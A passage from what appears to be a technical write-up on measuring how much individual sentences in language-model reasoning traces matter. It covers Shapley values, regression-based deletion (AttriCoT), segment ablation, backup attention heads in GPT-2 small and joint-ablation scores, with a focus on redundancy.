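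φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ].

Here n is the number of sentences, T runs over all groups that don't contain sentence i, and v is the success rate when only the sentences in the group are visible.

In the example, a statement adds 0.8 if the model sees it first, 0.16 if it comes second and 0.032 if it comes last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is

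(0.8 + 0.16 + 0.032) / 3 ≈ 0.331.

The three values add up to the joint effect of 0.992. Single-sentence ablation measures only what a sentence adds when all the others are already present, which is when a repeated statement adds the least.

*SkillShapley* (2026) compares Shapley values with scores from removing one step at a time, using written instructions for AI agents. For three sets of instructions with few steps, the researchers calculated exact Shapley values, then deleted steps in order of importance according to each score. Performance fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. Instructions may contain less repetition than reasoning traces, so the results don't show how large the advantage would be for traces.

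Calculating exact values requires testing every subset of sentences, which takes 1,024 tests for ten sentences and about 2 × 10^43 for 144. Sampling makes the calculation feasible. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which scores the mathematical expressions in a chain of thought, draws random groups of each size and compares the results with and without the expression being scored. Another option is to sample random orders. For one of the three statements, the contribution has a standard deviation of 0.34 across orders, so reaching a standard error of 0.03 takes about 125 orders. For a trace of 144 sentences, that many orders would require about 18,000 forced-answer tests, even if each test measures the success rate exactly.

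A sentence can still have a low Shapley value because other sentences repeat its content. If a trace states a result 20 times and any one statement is sure to be enough for the answer, each statement has a Shapley value of only 0.05. Shapley values also depend heavily on text that no model would write, since on average half of the other sentences are missing when a sentence is added. A random order can also add a result before the calculation that led the model to write it.

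### Fitting a model to many removals

A regression can estimate the contributions of all sentences at once from a set of removals. Wei and colleagues take this approach in their deletion method, AttriCoT. They model each text unit's average log-probability per token as a constant plus a separate contribution from every earlier unit that is present, with no interaction terms.

By default, each intervention in AttriCoT removes one unit. Wei and colleagues ran their experiments without regularisation, so the regression has just enough data to fit every removal perfectly, and each coefficient equals the change caused by removing that unit. Default AttriCoT is therefore a single-unit ablation and gives two redundant sentences a score of zero each.

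A variant doubles the number of interventions by adding random pairs of sentences. On GSM8K, it improved the score for perturbation curves by only 0.6% to 0.9%. One reason may be that random pairs rarely contain sentences that repeat each other. With 144 units, the variant tests 144 of the 10,296 possible pairs, or 1.4%.

The other problem is the equation itself. Take two sentences that are each enough for the right answer, and suppose the regression includes all four combinations equally often. The best fit gives each sentence a contribution of 0.5:

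| Visible sentences | True success rate | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

The regression now shows that the sentences matter, but not that either can replace the other. With a term for the product of the two indicators, it would fit the data exactly. Including such a term for every pair would add 10,296 unknowns, so the method would need either many more removals or the assumption that most interactions are zero. Wei and colleagues list both the linear equation and the single removals as limitations.

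Their evaluation removes units together, up to the top 20% of a ranking. Redundant sentences rank low under both AttriCoT and attention suppression, so the comparison can show which method is better but not how much both miss.

### Longer stretches of text

Removing a longer stretch also removes several sentences together, and it reduces the number of tests. Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues (2025), in *ThinKV*, a method for compressing the key-value cache, divide traces into segments of typically 100 to 300 tokens. They sort the segments into three types according to how many of the attention weights are close to zero:

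- reasoning
- execution, meaning calculation or writing code
- transition, meaning uncertainty and backtracking

An experiment with gpt-oss-20b compared the distributions of final answers with and without each segment, using 50 rollouts, on AIME mathematics problems and programming problems. Reasoning segments mattered most and transition segments least. However, a few transition segments contained backtracking, and the model went into an endless loop without them.

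Bogdan and colleagues, by contrast, found high scores for uncertainty management, which includes backtracking. The two studies used different models, units and categories, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. A type can also have a low average even if a few of its members matter a lot, as the exceptions show.

Dividing an average trace from *Thought Anchors* into 128-token segments would produce about 33 segments. Scoring them with 50 rollouts each would take about 3.5 million tokens, compared with 30 million for 100 rollouts at every sentence.

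Ablating larger units only helps with redundancy if the copies lie close together. In the base-16 trace, sentences 33 and 60 both state the decimal value, but they are nearly 800 tokens apart. Removing the segment that contains one would leave the other in place.

The choice of unit also affects how redundant a trace appears. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found 51% of sentences redundant, compared with 46% of numbered steps and 33% of paragraphs. The share falls partly because a paragraph has to stay if even one of its sentences is needed. Redundancy also fell with difficulty, from 58% on easy problems to 34% on hard ones, so results from easy problems may understate how much single sentences matter.

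### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers who ablate parts of a network face the same problem, but they have a well-studied case in which the backup components are known. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this case to test whether joint ablation can find the backups, though they ablated attention heads rather than sentences.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the correct name. Ablating all three reduces the logit difference between the correct name and the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

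Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads in several ways and used AUC to measure how well each ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best of the other scores from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the three main heads | 0.758 |
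| Increase in that effect when the three main heads are removed | 0.941 |

The increase works best because it excludes heads that matter whether or not the main heads are present. It also combines every interaction between a head and the removed group without testing each subset. Measuring it takes about two tests per head, plus the shared reference runs.

To check that the result didn't come from general damage to the network, Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did about as much harm, and the AUC fell to 0.40. In a broader test on 12 cases from four kinds of mechanism, the increase correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. This circuit may therefore be an unusually favourable case for finding backups.

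The method would be easy to adapt to sentences. A researcher could hide one sentence that states a needed result, then look for sentences whose effects have grown. In the three-statement example, hiding one raises the effect of each of the others from 0.032 to 0.16, and hiding two raises the last one's effect to 0.8. For the base-16 trace, hiding sentence 33 should make sentence 60 more important if the model uses them interchangeably. But the method needs a starting point, and for most traces nobody has identified the main sentences in the way that the three main heads in GPT-2 small had been identified.

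### A matching behavioural score

Counterfactual importance measures the effect of a single sentence, so it isn't the right comparison for ablating a group of sentences together. Adding up the sentences' individual scores doesn't solve this, because those scores can miss the same redundancy. The behavioural measure also has to exclude everything the group contributes.

Regeneration makes it hard to ablate several sentences together. If we hide sentences 33 and 60 but regenerate everything after sentence 33, the original sentence 60 no longer exists. The result is the same as hiding sentence 33 alone, and the model can write the value again. There are two ways to make the joint test meaningful.

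One way to ablate several sentences together is to keep the original text up to the last of them, hide them all, and regenerate only what follows. The behavioural counterpart deletes the same sentences from the text and samples rollouts from the same point. Both methods use separate rollouts from the full text up to that point as their baseline. They measure what the group adds beyond the sentences around it, but leave out any influence the group had on the sentences in between. Their results can differ because deleting sentences can shift the positions of the text that follows.

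The other way is to cut the trace before the group's first member, at position i, and keep only rollouts in which no later sentence resembles any sentence in the group G:

D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_g for all j ≥ i and all g in G) ‖ p(A) ].

This extends counterfactual++ importance, which excludes a single idea, to a whole group. It captures more of the group's influence, but few rollouts may pass the filter. If three ideas are each absent from half of the rollouts, independently of one another, only about 12 in 100 rollouts lack all three. With ten ideas, about one in 1,000 lacks them all. Redundant content is especially hard to exclude because the model tends to write it again. In the base-16 trace, the conversion is nearly finished by sentence 33, so almost every rollout will state 419,430. The behavioural score may then be impossible to estimate, even though the joint ablation still gives a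 result.

A researcher could instead replace every sentence in the group with a new one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* argues against replacing many steps at once, because the new sentences could have effects of their own and another model would have to write them consistently. Deletion avoids both problems but leaves gaps in the text.

Larger ablations also take the model further from the text it normally sees, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the missing content. The control for a joint ablation should be another group with the same number of sentences and similar lengths and positions. Choosing the control sentences at random works well because they will seldom include every copy of a value. If a researcher hides a random 20% of the sentences, the chance of hiding all three statements in the example is about 0.8%. For the same reason,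 random groups are a poor way to look for redundancy.
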